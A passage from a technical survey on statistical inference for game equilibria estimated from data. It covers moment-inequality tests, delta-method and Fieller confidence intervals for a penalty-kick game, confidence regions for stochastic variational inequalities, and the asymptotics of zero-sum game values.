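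When testing whether a profile is an equilibrium, the researcher knows some of the slackness in advance. If the null hypothesis is true, comparisons between strategies the profile uses always bind, so only comparisons with unused strategies have unknown slackness. Selection therefore cannot change how strict the test is for a profile that uses every strategy, but it can help a great deal for profiles that leave most strategies unused.

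### Bounding the slackness first

In *A Practical Two-Step Method for Testing Moment Inequalities*, Romano, Shaikh and Wolf (2014) replace the decision to keep or drop an inequality with a confidence bound on its slackness. They assign a small part $\beta$ of the 5% error probability to the bounds and the rest to the test, and suggest $\beta=0.5\%$.

Let $K$ be the $1-\beta$ quantile of $\max_j(-Z_j)$. With probability about $1-\beta$, every $h_j$ is at most $t_j+K$. Under the null hypothesis $h_j$ is also at most zero, so the researcher sets

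$$s_j=\min\{t_j+K,\,0\},\qquad \hat c=\text{quantile of }\max_j\,(Z_j+s_j)\text{ at level }1-0.05+\beta.$$

Simulation or the bootstrap supplies both quantiles. The test can wrongly reject either because the bounds fail, which has probability at most $\beta$ in the limit, or because they hold but the statistic exceeds the cutoff, which has probability at most $5\%-\beta$. The total is therefore at most 5%, uniformly over the allowed distributions. Romano and colleagues also show that the largest rejection probability is at least $5\%-\beta$, so at the suggested $\beta$ it is at most half a percentage point below 5%.

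Because the bounds are one-sided and the cutoff rises with each $s_j$, the worst case is always the corner where every $h_j$ equals its bound. This removes the need for a numerical search and keeps the method practical with hundreds of inequalities. In simulations with two, four and ten inequalities, Romano and colleagues found the method almost as powerful as the test of Andrews and Barwick.

For 200 inequalities with independent errors, $K$ is about 4.06. An alternative estimated to be worse by 4 standard errors counts as fully binding, because its true slackness could be zero. One estimated to be worse by 5 standard errors counts as slack by 0.94 standard errors, and one worse by 10 has practically no effect on the cutoff.

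The original proof keeps the number of inequalities fixed while the sample grows. *A Practical Method for Testing Many Moment Inequalities* gives weak assumptions under which the same procedure remains valid without that restriction.

### More inequalities than draws

The normal approximation is less reliable when there are many inequalities and few draws, because the test depends on the far tails of the distribution. Chernozhukov and colleagues developed cutoffs for this case, using the maximum statistic. The simplest is the self-normalized cutoff

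$$c^{SN}=\frac{z}{\sqrt{1-z^2/n}},\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}(1-0.05/p).$$

The self-normalized critical value is the Bonferroni value adjusted slightly upward because the standard errors are estimated. With 200 inequalities, it is 3.71 for 100 draws and 3.53 for 400. It requires no simulation, which is convenient when the researcher has to test thousands of profiles.

The second cutoff uses the correlations through a multiplier bootstrap. Let $X_{ij}$ be the $j$-th gain in draw $i$, $\bar X_j$ its average and $\hat\tau_j$ its estimated standard deviation. The researcher generates independent standard normal numbers $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$ and computes

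$$W=\max_j\ \frac{1}{\sqrt n\,\hat\tau_j}\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i\,(X_{ij}-\bar X_j).$$

Repeating this many times with new $\epsilon_i$ gives a distribution for $W$, and the cutoff is its 95% quantile. Each draw has one multiplier for all its gains, so the bootstrap preserves the correlations among them, and near-duplicate inequalities add little to the cutoff.

Both cutoffs also have two-step versions. The first step drops every inequality with $t_j$ below $-2c(\beta)$, where $c(\beta)$ is the one-step cutoff for a small error probability $\beta$. The second step recomputes the cutoff for the remaining inequalities at level $5\%-2\beta$. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend $\beta=0.1\%$ for the bootstrap version.

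The false rejection probability exceeds 5% by at most $Cn^{-c}$, for positive constants $c$ and $C$, uniformly over a large class of distributions. The number of inequalities, $p$, may be far larger than $n$. The cutoff grows only like $\sqrt{\log p}$, and the tests reliably detect a violation once it exceeds roughly $\sqrt{2\log p/n}$ standard deviations of a single draw. When $p$ grows with $n$, no test can achieve a faster rate.

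The theorems do not determine how large $n$ must be in a particular application, because their constants are unknown. For normal data, $n$ must be large relative to $(\log p)^3$ in the self-normalized theorem and $(\log p)^9$ in the bootstrap theorem. With $p = 200$ inequalities, $(\log p)^3$ is about 150 and $(\log p)^9$ is about 3.3 million. For a few hundred draws, the justification for the bootstrap therefore comes mainly from simulations.

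### What selection saves

The table compares the methods for 400 draws and 200 inequalities with independent errors. Five of the estimated gains are near zero or positive, and the other 195 all lie 4, 7 or 12 standard errors below zero. The cutoffs come from adding the tail probabilities of the individual inequalities, which is almost exact here.

| Method | 4 below zero | 7 below zero | 12 below zero |
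|---|---|---|---|
| All binding (Bonferroni) | 3.48 | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| Moment selection, $\kappa_n=\log n$ | 3.48 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Moment selection, $\kappa_n=\sqrt{\log n}$ | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Romano and colleagues, $\beta=0.5\%$ | 3.51 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Self-normalized, one step | 3.53 | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| Self-normalized, two steps, $\beta=0.1\%$ | 3.55 | 3.55 | 2.36 |

When the other alternatives are clearly bad, every selection method lowers the cutoff to about 2.35. The methods differ in how bad an alternative must be before they drop its inequality. The two-step self-normalized test drops an inequality only if its estimated gain is about 9 standard errors below zero. When they drop nothing, the two-step tests have slightly higher cutoffs than their one-step counterparts, because they use part of the 5% on the first step.

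Subsampling with subsets of 40 would shrink a slackness of 4 standard errors to 1.26. If the normal approximation held in such small subsets, the cutoff in the first column would be about 2.48, well below the cutoff from moment selection with $\kappa_n=\log n$. This is an example of the reversal that Canay and Shaikh describe. However, the approximation is doubtful with 40 draws and 200 inequalities.

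Chernozhukov and colleagues tested their methods on samples of 400 with 200, 500 or 1,000 inequalities. When the null hypothesis was true, the highest rejection rate among their own tests was 7.7%, for a one-step bootstrap with 500 uncorrelated inequalities. In one design with 1,000 binding inequalities and correlations of 0.9, the bootstrap tests rejected between 4.8% and 5.2% of the time, while the self-normalized tests never rejected. The self-normalized tests also lost power when correlations were substantial. With correlations of 0.5, they detected a violation about 20% of the time, compared with about 40% for the bootstrap.

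Selection made a larger difference. In a design with 1,000 inequalities, of which 5% were slightly violated and 90% were slack by about 15 standard errors, selection raised the power of the multiplier bootstrap from about 40% to about 90%. Chernozhukov and colleagues also proposed a third step that drops inequalities whose expected values barely change near the parameter being tested, since these provide little information about nearby false values. In another design, this step raised the power of the empirical bootstrap, which resamples whole observations, from about 50% to 80%.

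The same simulations included an existing moment-selection test that sums squared violations and was designed to be uniformly valid in the limit for inequalities with a special structure. The test rejected a true hypothesis about 15% of the time when applied to 1,000 uncorrelated binding inequalities without that structure.

Adding inequalities can still help. In a simulated entry game with three firms and 5,000 markets, Chernozhukov and colleagues tested values of the payoff parameters with either 16 inequalities or a sharper list of 254. The longer list raised the rejection rate for one false value from 70% to 99%. For another, it lowered the rate from 48% to 34%, because the extra inequalities raised the cutoff but added little information. Tests with either list rejected the true value at most 3.8% of the time.

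For a simulated or tournament game with many strategies, the two-step bootstrap and the method of Romano and colleagues seem the most practical defaults. Both use the correlations, remain feasible for long lists and account for mistakes in selection. If the researcher sampled each combination of strategies separately, they can replace the resampled draws with normal noise that has the estimated covariance matrix of the gains. These cutoffs give coverage of each equilibrium when applied profile by profile, but not necessarily of the whole set.

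### Recent methods and a test for monotone strategies

Newer work tries to avoid tuning parameters or allow for extra unknowns. *Inference in partially identified models with many moment inequalities using Lasso* selects inequalities with the Lasso, a penalised regression method, and reports power that compares favourably with that of the corresponding two-step test of Chernozhukov and colleagues. In *Inference for Linear Conditional Moment Inequalities*, Andrews, Roth and Pakes recommend a hybrid of two cutoffs, one that treats every inequality as binding and a conditional one that is insensitive to slack inequalities. *Testing Inequalities Linear in Nuisance Parameters* (2025) gives an algebraic formula for a cutoff that adapts to unknown slackness without a tuning parameter.

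Fang (2026), in *Inference for Moment Inequalities with Nuisance Functions*, extends the method of Romano and colleagues to inequalities that contain a function estimated from the same data. The ordinary sample variance can be wrong for these inequalities, for example when payoffs are based on a fitted demand curve. Fang derives a corrected variance and proves that the resulting confidence region is uniformly valid.

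Moment selection is also still used. *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates* (2026) uses it for a continuum of inequalities, and *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to games in which each player has private information. In an auction, for example, each bidder knows only their own valuation, and a strategy assigns a bid to every valuation. The theory usually predicts that higher valuations lead to higher bids, but the researcher sees only the bids.

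Hsu and colleagues get around this by recovering the valuation that would make each bid optimal. Consider a first-price auction with $N$ bidders who draw independent valuations from the same distribution. Let $G$ be the distribution function of bids and $g$ its density. A bid of $b$ wins with probability $P(b)=G(b)^{N-1}$ and costs $T(b)=b\,G(b)^{N-1}$ on average. A bidder with valuation $v$ maximises $vP(b)-T(b)$, so an optimal bid satisfies

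$$v=\frac{T'(b)}{P'(b)}=b+\frac{G(b)}{(N-1)\,g(b)}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the distribution of bids. If the right-hand side falls anywhere as $b$ rises, no monotone equilibrium can explain the bids. Hsu and colleagues express the requirement that it be nondecreasing as a countable list of moment inequalities. They combine the squared violations into one statistic and obtain the critical value from a bootstrap with moment selection. They prove that the test controls size asymptotically and detects any fixed violation in large enough samples.

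The monotonicity test was applied to procurement auctions for asphalt paving that earlier research had examined for cartels. It did not reject monotonicity in the data set where that research had found no collusion, and it gave evidence against monotonicity in the data sets where the research had found collusion. A rejection alone does not prove collusion, because it can also occur when bidders are asymmetric, have dependent private information, or make mistakes.

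## Limit distributions around an isolated equilibrium

Testing every strategy profile works even when a game has ties or several equilibria. An ordinary estimate with a standard error is easier to compute and report, and it is enough when the equilibrium is isolated, the researcher knows which strategies players use in it, and small errors in the payoffs change it only slightly.

### The delta method

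Let $\theta$ be the vector of probabilities of the strategies in use, leaving out one per player because each player's probabilities sum to one. In equilibrium every player is indifferent among the strategies they use. These conditions give as many equations as unknowns, and we write them together as $H(\theta;u)=0$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $H$ with respect to $\theta$ at the true equilibrium. In a regular game $J$ is invertible.

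The estimated equilibrium $\hat\theta$ solves the same equations with $\hat u$ in place of $u$. Unused strategies are strictly worse in the true game, so in large samples they also look worse in the estimated one, and the list of strategies in use stays the same. A first-order expansion gives

$$0=H(\hat\theta;\hat u)\approx H(\theta;\hat u)+J(\hat\theta-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\theta-\theta\approx -J^{-1}H(\theta;\hat u).$$

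The vector $H(\theta;\hat u)$ contains the estimated payoff differences at the true equilibrium. Their true values are zero, so the vector is pure sampling noise, approximately normal with some covariance matrix $\Omega$. Therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx J^{-1}\,\Omega\,(J^{-1})^{\top}.$$

Statisticians call this the delta method. In practice, the researcher computes $J$ and $\Omega$ at the estimated equilibrium. The same payoff noise causes a larger error in $\hat\theta$ when payoff differences respond weakly to the probabilities, because $J$ is then small.

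### The kicker's interval

In the penalty game, a correct guess by the keeper lowers the scoring chance of a left kick by $g_L=0.95-0.58=0.37$ and that of a right kick by $g_R=0.93-0.70=0.23$. In these terms the keeper's indifference condition is $p\,g_L=(1-p)\,g_R$, and the equilibrium probability found earlier is

$$p=\frac{g_R}{g_L+g_R}=\frac{0.23}{0.60}=0.383.$$

The derivatives of $p$ with respect to the four scoring rates are $\pm p/D$ for left kicks and $\pm(1-p)/D$ for right kicks, where $D=g_L+g_R$ is the denominator of $p$. Each rate is estimated from 200 kicks, so a rate of $r$ has variance $r(1-r)/200$.

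| Scoring rate | Estimate | Standard error | Derivative of $p$ | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick left, keeper left | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.64 | 24% |
| Kick left, keeper right | 0.95 | 0.015 | −0.64 | 5% |
| Kick right, keeper left | 0.93 | 0.018 | 1.03 | 17% |
| Kick right, keeper right | 0.70 | 0.032 | −1.03 | 54% |

Multiplying each squared derivative by the variance of its rate and summing the products gives a variance of 0.00205. The standard error is 0.045, and the 95% interval for the kicker's probability of going left is 0.295 to 0.472.

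More than half of the variance comes from the last rate. Another 200 kicks in which both the kicker and the keeper go right would reduce the standard error to 0.039, whereas another 200 in which the kicker goes left and the keeper goes right would barely change it.

The same calculation gives a standard error of 0.044 for the keeper's estimated probability and an interval of 0.33 to 0.50. The kicker's and keeper's estimates have a correlation of 0.60 because both depend on the same four rates. A joint 95% region for the two probabilities is therefore a tilted ellipse, which extends from 0.27 to 0.49 for the kicker and from 0.31 to 0.53 for the keeper.

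### A denominator near zero

The formula for $p$ divides by $D$, which is 11 standard errors above zero in the example. If guessing correctly hardly helped the keeper, $D$ would be small and the interval could be very unreliable.

To see how badly, suppose the researcher knows $g_R$ exactly from a very long record of right kicks. Only $g_L$ is uncertain, and its estimate has a normal error with standard error $s$. The estimate $\hat D$ then also has standard error $s$, and the delta-method standard error of $\hat p=g_R/\hat D$ is $g_R\,s/\hat D^2$. The interval contains the true $p$ exactly when

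$$|\hat D|\,|\hat D-D|\le 1.96\,s\,D.$$

Its coverage depends only on the size of $D$ in standard errors:

| $D/s$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 95% interval | 34% | 68% | 81% | 89% | 93% | 95% |

These figures assume that the researcher applies the formula even when $\hat p$ is outside $[0, 1]$. If noise makes $\hat D$ too large, $\hat p$ is too close to zero, and the reported standard error is too small because it divides by $\hat D^2$. The interval is pointwise valid but not uniformly valid, since its coverage falls towards zero as $D/s$ approaches zero.

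Fieller's method, named after the statistician E. C. Fieller, avoids the division by testing the indifference condition directly. At the true $p$, the quantity $(1-p)\hat g_R-p\,\hat g_L$ has mean zero whatever the value of $D$. The method keeps every candidate $p$ for which

$$\big|(1-p)\,\hat g_R-p\,\hat g_L\big|\le 1.96\sqrt{(1-p)^2v_R+p^2v_L},$$

where $v_R$ and $v_L$ are the variances of $\hat g_R$ and $\hat g_L$, here 0.00138 and 0.00146. Squaring both sides turns this into a quadratic inequality in $p$, whose solution for the kicker is 0.290 to 0.470. This is almost the same as the delta-method interval, as it should be when $D$ is far from zero. In fact the delta method uses the same inequality, except that it evaluates the right-hand side at $\hat p$ for every candidate. With normal errors and known variances, Fieller's method has exactly 95% coverage in every column of the table.

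When $\hat D$ is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the solution of the quadratic is no longer a bounded interval. The region can then be the whole range from 0 to 1, or two separate pieces, one at each end of that range. Suppose the estimated scoring rates are 0.79 when the keeper guesses correctly and 0.80 otherwise, each from 200 kicks. Fieller's method keeps every $p$, which is correct because the data are consistent with $g_L=g_R=0$, in which case the keeper is indifferent at every $p$.

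With more than two strategies per player, the researcher can test all the indifference equations jointly, as when testing individual profiles for equilibrium.

### Equilibria at the edge of the strategy space

The delta method assumes that unused strategies stay unused in the estimated game. This is doubtful when an equilibrium lies at the edge of the strategy space and a player would lose almost nothing by moving away from the edge. A general theory for such cases writes the equilibrium as a variational inequality, the problem of finding a point $x$ in a set $S$ such that

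$$(y-x)^\top f(x)\ge 0\quad\text{for every } y\in S.$$

For a finite game, $x$ is the strategy profile, $S$ is the set of all profiles, and $f$ gives the negative of each pure strategy's expected payoff. The condition means that no player can gain by moving probability between strategies. If players choose quantities such as outputs or prices, $f$ gives the negative of each player's marginal payoff, and the condition characterises an equilibrium when each player's payoff is concave in their own choice. In a stochastic variational inequality, $f$ is an expected value, which the researcher replaces with a sample average.

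A single firm chooses an output $x\ge 0$ and has marginal profit $\theta-x/2$, so it produces $2\theta$ if $\theta$ is positive and nothing otherwise. The estimate $\hat\theta$ is normally distributed around $\theta$ with standard error $s$. If the true $\theta$ is zero, the estimated output is exactly zero in half of all samples and follows the positive half of a normal distribution in the rest. Because this distribution is asymmetric, a symmetric interval around the estimate does not suit it.

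The normal map replaces $x$ with a variable that carries more information. Let $z=x-f(x)$, and let $\Pi_S(z)$ be the point of $S$ closest to $z$. Then $x$ solves the variational inequality exactly when $x=\Pi_S(z)$ and

$$f(\Pi_S(z))+z-\Pi_S(z)=0.$$

When $x$ is in the interior of $S$, $z$ equals $x$. When $x$ is on the boundary, $z$ also measures how strongly incentives push against the constraint. For the firm, $z=2\theta$ if $\theta>0$ and $z=\theta$ if $\theta<0$, so $z$ still varies with $\theta$ when output is zero.

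At a true $\theta$ of zero, the estimate of $z$ is $2\hat\theta$ on one side and $\hat\theta$ on the other. Its distribution therefore consists of two normal halves, the positive one twice as wide. The general result has the same form. Let $z_0$ be the true value and $z_n$ the estimate from $n$ draws. Under smoothness and moment conditions,

$$\sqrt n\,(z_n-z_0)\Rightarrow (L_K)^{-1}(Y),$$

where $Y$ is a normal vector and $L_K$ is the derivative of the normal map at $z_0$. The set $S$ divides the space of $z$ into cells according to which constraints bind. Inside a cell $L_K$ is an ordinary matrix and the limit is normal. On a border between cells $L_K$ uses a different matrix in each direction, so the limit is piecewise normal.

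### Confidence regions from the normal map

$L_K$ is hard to estimate because it depends on whether $z_0$ lies on a border, and the estimate $z_n$ almost never does. *Confidence Intervals for Stochastic Variational Inequalities* (Lamm, 2015) traces this line of work to Demir's 2000 dissertation, which substituted computable quantities for the unknown ones without proving that the limit still holds. *Confidence Regions for Stochastic Variational Inequalities* (Lu and Budhiraja, 2013) gave the first justified method. It averages the derivatives from all cells near $z_n$, using a distance cutoff that shrinks more slowly than the sampling error. With high probability, these are exactly the cells whose borders meet at $z_0$. The resulting region can consist of parts of several ellipses joined together.

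Lu (2014), in *Symmetric Confidence Regions and Confidence Intervals for Normal Map Formulations*, found a simpler region that uses only the derivative at the estimate. Call this derivative $M_n$, and let $\Sigma_n$ be the sample covariance matrix of the draws of $f$ at the estimated solution. For $q$ unknowns, the region is

$$\Big\{z:\ n\,[M_n(z-z_n)]^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}[M_n(z-z_n)]\le\chi^2_q(\alpha)\Big\},$$

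where $\chi^2_q(\alpha)$ is the chi-squared cutoff with $q$ degrees of freedom. With high probability this is a single ellipsoid.

This works even though $M_n$ need not approach $L_K$, because $z_n$ and $z_0$ eventually lie in the same closed cell. The matrix that applies from $z_n$ towards $z_0$ therefore also applies in the opposite direction. For the firm with $\theta=0$, the region is $z_n\pm3.92s$ when $\hat\theta$ is positive and $z_n\pm1.96s$ when it is negative. In both cases it contains the true value, zero, exactly when $|\hat\theta|\le1.96s$, which happens 95% of the time. Projecting the region onto $S$ gives a region for $x$ with at least the same coverage.

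Lu tested the method on problems with known solutions, using 200 samples for each setting. In one problem with two unknowns, the true solution was at a corner where four cells meet. The box around the 90% ellipse covered the solution in 85.5% of samples of 10 draws and 92% of samples of 30 draws. With ten unknowns and 50 draws, the corresponding boxes covered the solution in 98 to 99% of samples. A box around a ten-dimensional ellipsoid is much larger than the ellipsoid, so these intervals were wide.

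The coverage guarantee is pointwise, and in the firm example coverage can fall to 81% at any sample size. Suppose $\theta=0.98s$, so that the true output is $1.96s$. In 16% of samples $\hat\theta$ is negative, and the projected region then ends at $\hat\theta+1.96s$ or at zero, below the true output. The region misses on the other side in another 2.5% of samples. Test inversion is safer here, because converting each end of the ordinary interval $\hat\theta\pm1.96s$ into an output gives a region that covers the true output with at least 95% probability for every $\theta$.

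### Intervals for one probability or output

A researcher often wants an interval for one component of the solution, without the extra width needed to cover all components at once. Lu's individual interval uses the ordinary standard error implied by $M_n$. It has the stated asymptotic coverage if at most two cells meet at $z_0$, because the normal distribution is symmetric and each cell then occupies half of the space around $z_0$. With more cells, the coverage can differ from the stated level. In the ten-variable tests, Lu reported results for two components, whose 90% intervals covered the true values in 78 to 88% of samples.

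*Individual confidence intervals for true solutions to stochastic variational inequalities* (Lamm, Lu and Budhiraja, 2014) developed three alternatives. The first calculates a half-width from the entire piecewise-normal distribution. The second conditions on the piece in which the estimate falls, which requires much less computation. In one example with five unknowns, the distribution had 32 pieces, but the second method needed only one in each sample of 2,000 draws.

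In a two-variable example, Lamm and colleagues generated 2,000 samples of 2,000 draws each. Lu's intervals and the first two alternatives all had overall coverage between 94.7% and 95.5%. For the second variable, the coverage of Lu's intervals ranged from 92% to 100% depending on the piece, so their overall coverage partly reflects errors that cancel out.

The third method gives intervals for $x$ directly, which is useful when $S$ is not a box and projecting one component at a time would not give a meaningful interval. In the same example, coverage was 95.3% to 97.3% across sample sizes. It exceeded 95% because the method returns a single point when the estimate falls in a piece where the component stays at its bound. In 824 of the 2,000 largest samples, it correctly returned exactly zero.

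Reporting zero is risky if the true value might be slightly positive. For the firm, the method returns zero whenever $\hat\theta$ is negative. If $\theta=0.1s$, this happens in 46% of samples, and the interval then excludes the firm's small positive output. Its overall coverage is only about 51%.

### Which equilibria the assumptions exclude

Lu's main assumption is that $L_K$ is a homeomorphism, a one-to-one and onto map with a continuous inverse. The equilibrium is then locally unique, and every slightly perturbed problem has exactly one solution near it. The assumption excludes any equilibrium that belongs to a continuum, such as those in the U-or-D game with $\delta=0$. It also excludes some isolated equilibria, including Bottom and Right in the Top-and-Left game, which can disappear after a small payoff error.

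The isolation assumption allows other equilibria farther away. Each of the three equilibria in Bach or Stravinsky, for example, has its own limit distribution. But a confidence region around one estimated equilibrium covers only the true equilibrium near it, and only if the solver returns an estimate of that same equilibrium in every sample. If the solver sometimes switches to another, its results follow a mixture distribution that the theory does not describe.

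For two-player games with finitely many strategies, the assumption also rules out ties, in which an unused strategy earns as much as the strategies in use. In a tie, the piece of $L_K$ where the player starts to use that strategy has one more unknown probability but no additional equation to determine it, so the piece has no inverse. All equilibria that satisfy the assumption are therefore regular, and the delta method gives the same limit for their probabilities. Piecewise limits matter mainly for continuous choices such as output, although they can also arise in finite games with three or more players.

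### Updating after every draw

The methods so far solve the game once, using all the data. Stochastic approximation instead updates a running solution after each draw and does not need to store the data. *Stochastic Approximation Based Confidence Regions for Stochastic Variational Inequalities* (Yan and Liu, 2022) derives confidence regions for one such algorithm, stochastic dual averaging. The algorithm evaluates $f$ with the latest draw, multiplies the result by a step size that shrinks over time, and adds it to a running total. The next solution is the point of $S$ closest to minus that total.

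Yan and Liu prove that the average of these solutions is asymptotically normal. Its covariance matrix has the same form as in the delta method but is restricted to directions in which the binding constraints still bind. They prove a similar result for the last solution, which is less sensitive than the average to a poor starting point. The researcher can estimate the covariance matrix by plugging in estimated derivatives or by using the variation between batches of successive solutions.

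The choice between these two estimates made a large difference in Yan and Liu's test problem, which had two unknowns and an interior solution. Over 1,000 replications, 90% regions based on the average and the plug-in estimate had coverage of 82% after 1,000 draws and 88% after 5,000. With the batch estimate, coverage was only 14% and 20%. Yan and Liu attribute the shortfall to correlation between batches, which makes the estimated variance too small.

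Their assumptions are stricter than Lu's. They require a unique solution and exclude ties at the edge, so the limit is normal rather than piecewise normal. They also require $h^\top\nabla f(x)\,h$ to be positive for every nonzero direction $h$ in which the binding constraints continue to bind, where $\nabla f(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. No mixed equilibrium of a finite game satisfies this condition. In the penalty game, for example, changing only the kicker's probability does not change the difference between the kicker's payoffs from going left and right, so the expression is zero and the theorem does not apply. The theorem can apply to firms choosing outputs with decreasing marginal profits.

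## The value and optimal strategies of zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, as in the penalty example. Each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium and changes continuously with the entries of the payoff matrix. A confidence interval for this payoff therefore avoids most of the difficulties that ties create. The players' optimal strategies are as sensitive to small errors as in other games, but they are much easier to compute.

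### One value and two convex sets

Let $A$ be the matrix of the row player's payoffs. The row player chooses a mixture $p$ of rows to make the payoff high, and the column player chooses a mixture $q$ of columns to make it low. By von Neumann's minimax theorem,

$$v(A)=\max_p\min_q\, p^\top A q=\min_q\max_p\, p^\top A q.$$

The value $v$ of a finite two-player zero-sum game is the largest expected payoff that the row player can guarantee, which equals the smallest to which the column player can limit the row player. Let $P$ be the set of row strategies that guarantee at least $v$, and $Q$ the set of column strategies that limit the row player to at most $v$. Any member of $P$ forms an equilibrium with any member of $Q$, so the equilibrium set is $P\times Q$. Equilibrium sets of other games need not have this product form. In Bach or Stravinsky, if each player uses a strategy from a different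 pure equilibrium, they go to different concerts, which is not an equilibrium.

Linear programming finds both sets. As Cosson and Massoulié (2026), in *The value of random zero-sum games*, set out, each player has a linear program, and the two programs are dual to each other. In the notation used here, the row player's program is

$$\text{maximise } v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_iA_{ij}\ge v\ \text{ for every column } j,\qquad \sum_i p_i=1,\quad p\ge 0.$$

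Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, which makes these games much easier to solve than general ones. The sets $P$ and $Q$ are also convex, with finitely many corners. *Patience of Matrix Games* (2012) restates a theorem of Shapley and Snow that each set consists of all mixtures of finitely many basic solutions.

The value is continuous for a simple reason. Adding $\Delta$ to every payoff adds $\Delta$ to the value, and raising a single payoff can never lower it. Hence

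$$|v(\hat A)-v(A)|\le\max_{i,j}|\hat A_{ij}-A_{ij}|.$$

Linear programs do not have this property in general. *Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program* (2016) notes that arbitrarily small errors in the constraint coefficients can change the optimal value by a large amount. The program for a game is an exception because lowering $v$ slightly always makes up for a small error in the payoffs.

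The same argument gives a confidence interval that is valid with any pattern of ties. Suppose that, with probability at least 95%, every true payoff lies between the corresponding entries of matrices $L$ and $U$. Then the value lies between $v(L)$ and $v(U)$ with at least that probability, and computing the interval takes only two linear programs. In the penalty game with 200 kicks per rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval from 0.68 to 0.91. Normal margins of 2.50 standard errors for each of the four rates give a narrower interval, from 0.73 to 0.86.

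### The limit of the estimated value

The errors in different payoffs partly cancel, so a large-sample interval can be much narrower. Write $\hat A=A+Z/\sqrt n$, where $Z$ is approximately normal noise, and let $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ be optimal strategies in the estimated game. Any $p$ in $P$ earns at most $v(\hat A)$ against $\hat q$ in the estimated game and at least $v(A)$ in the true one. Therefore

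$$v(\hat A)\ \ge\ p^\top\hat A\hat q\ =\ p^\top A\hat q+\frac{p^\top Z\hat q}{\sqrt n}\ \ge\ v(A)+\frac{p^\top Z\hat q}{\sqrt n}.$$

The same reasoning for the column player gives $v(\hat A)\le v(A)+\hat p^\top Zq/\sqrt n$ for any $q$ in $Q$. As the sample grows, $\hat p$ approaches $P$ and $\hat q$ approaches $Q$. The lower bound then becomes at least $\min_{q\in Q}\max_{p\in P}p^\top Zq$, and the upper bound at most $\max_{p\in P}\min_{q\in Q}p^\top Zq$. These two numbers are equal by the minimax theorem, so

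$$\sqrt n\,\big(v(\hat A)-v(A)\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \max_{p\in P}\,\min_{q\in Q}\ p^\top Z q.$$

The limit is the value of a game with noise as payoffs, where players may use only strategies that are optimal in the true game. Mills found the corresponding directional derivative of the value in 1956, and Shapiro later developed the asymptotics of estimated minimax problems. *Minimax asymptotics* (2025) derives limits for the values and solutions of general minimax problems, and calls the existing literature on them extremely scarce.

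If each player has only one optimal strategy, the limit is $p^\top Zq$, a fixed weighted sum of the payoff errors, and is normal. *Statistical inference and hypotheses testing of risk averse stochastic programs* (2016) proves a similar result for a class of convex minimax problems, and shows that the variance can be estimated from the sample. With independent payoff errors, the variance of the estimated value of a game is approximately

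$$\sum_{i,j}p_i^2\,q_j^2\,\operatorname{Var}(\hat A_{ij}).$$

In the penalty game this gives a standard error of 0.014 and a 95% interval of 0.768 to 0.824. The kicker's probability of going left had a standard error of 0.045, but this uncertainty does not enter the formula. The keeper's equilibrium mixture makes the kicker indifferent, so a small error in the kicker's mixture does not change the expected payoff against it.

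### Many optimal strategies

When there are several optimal strategies, the limit is generally not normal. Suppose the column player has only one strategy and the row player has ten equally good ones. Then $P$ contains every mixture of the ten, and the limit is the largest of ten payoff errors. If each payoff is a win rate of 50% estimated from 200 games, the estimated value is on average about 5 percentage points too high. An ordinary 95% interval around it, based on the standard error of the strategy with the highest estimated payoff, covers the true value only 78% of the time.

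Ties for both players can have the opposite effect. If both have $k$ strategies and all $k^2$ true payoffs are equal, every strategy is optimal, and the error in the estimated value equals the value of a game whose payoffs are the estimation errors. Cosson and Massoulié proved that, for independent normal payoffs with variance one, the value of such a game has a standard deviation of order $1/k$. Zhou (2026), in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*, found the constant. If each payoff error has standard deviation $s$, the error in the estimated value has a standard deviation of about $\pi s/(2k)$ for large $k$, and its distribution is close to normal.

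Zhou also proved that the squared probabilities in each player's optimal strategy sum to about $\pi/k$. Substituting this into the usual variance formula gives a standard error of $\pi s/k$, twice the correct value. The ordinary interval is therefore too narrow when only one player has many tied strategies and far too wide when all payoffs are equal.

Simulating the correct limit requires $P$ and $Q$, but the estimated game usually has only one optimal strategy per player even when the true game has many. The ordinary bootstrap also fails when there are ties. A slowly shrinking regret tolerance would recover $P$ and $Q$ in the limit, but the researcher has to choose the tolerance.

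Splitting the sample avoids this choice. The researcher computes $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ from one half of the data and estimates the payoffs again, as $\tilde A$, from the other half. Whatever $\hat p$ is, its worst expected payoff in the true game is at most the value, and the row player's best payoff against $\hat q$ is at least the value. This leads to the interval

$$\Big[\ \min_j\big\{(\hat p^\top\tilde A)_j-1.96\,\mathrm{se}_j\big\},\ \ \max_i\big\{(\tilde A\hat q)_i+1.96\,\mathrm{se}_i\big\}\ \Big],$$

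where $\mathrm{se}_j$ and $\mathrm{se}_i$ are the standard errors of the estimated payoffs next to them. No correction for the number of strategies is necessary. The lower end can exceed the value only if it overstates the payoff against the column that is truly worst for $\hat p$, which happens in at most 2.5% of samples. The same holds for the upper end. If both halves of the penalty data gave the same rates, the interval would be 0.74 to 0.85, about twice as wide as the ordinary one. It keeps its coverage with any ties, provided that the normal approximation is good.

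### Limits for the optimal strategies

For the strategies, the closest general theory concerns linear programs with random data. Liu, Bunea and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Asymptotic confidence sets for random linear programs*, consider the problem

$$\text{minimise } c^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad Mx=b,\quad x\ge0,$$

where $M$ and $c$ are known and the researcher has only an estimate $b_n$ of $b$. Their main example is optimal transport, the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another, with $b$ containing probabilities estimated from samples. They assume that $\sqrt n(b_n-b)$, or the same difference with another scaling, converges to some random vector $G$.

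If the true solution $x^*$ is unique, the scaled difference between the estimated solutions and $x^*$ converges to the set of solutions of a second linear program:

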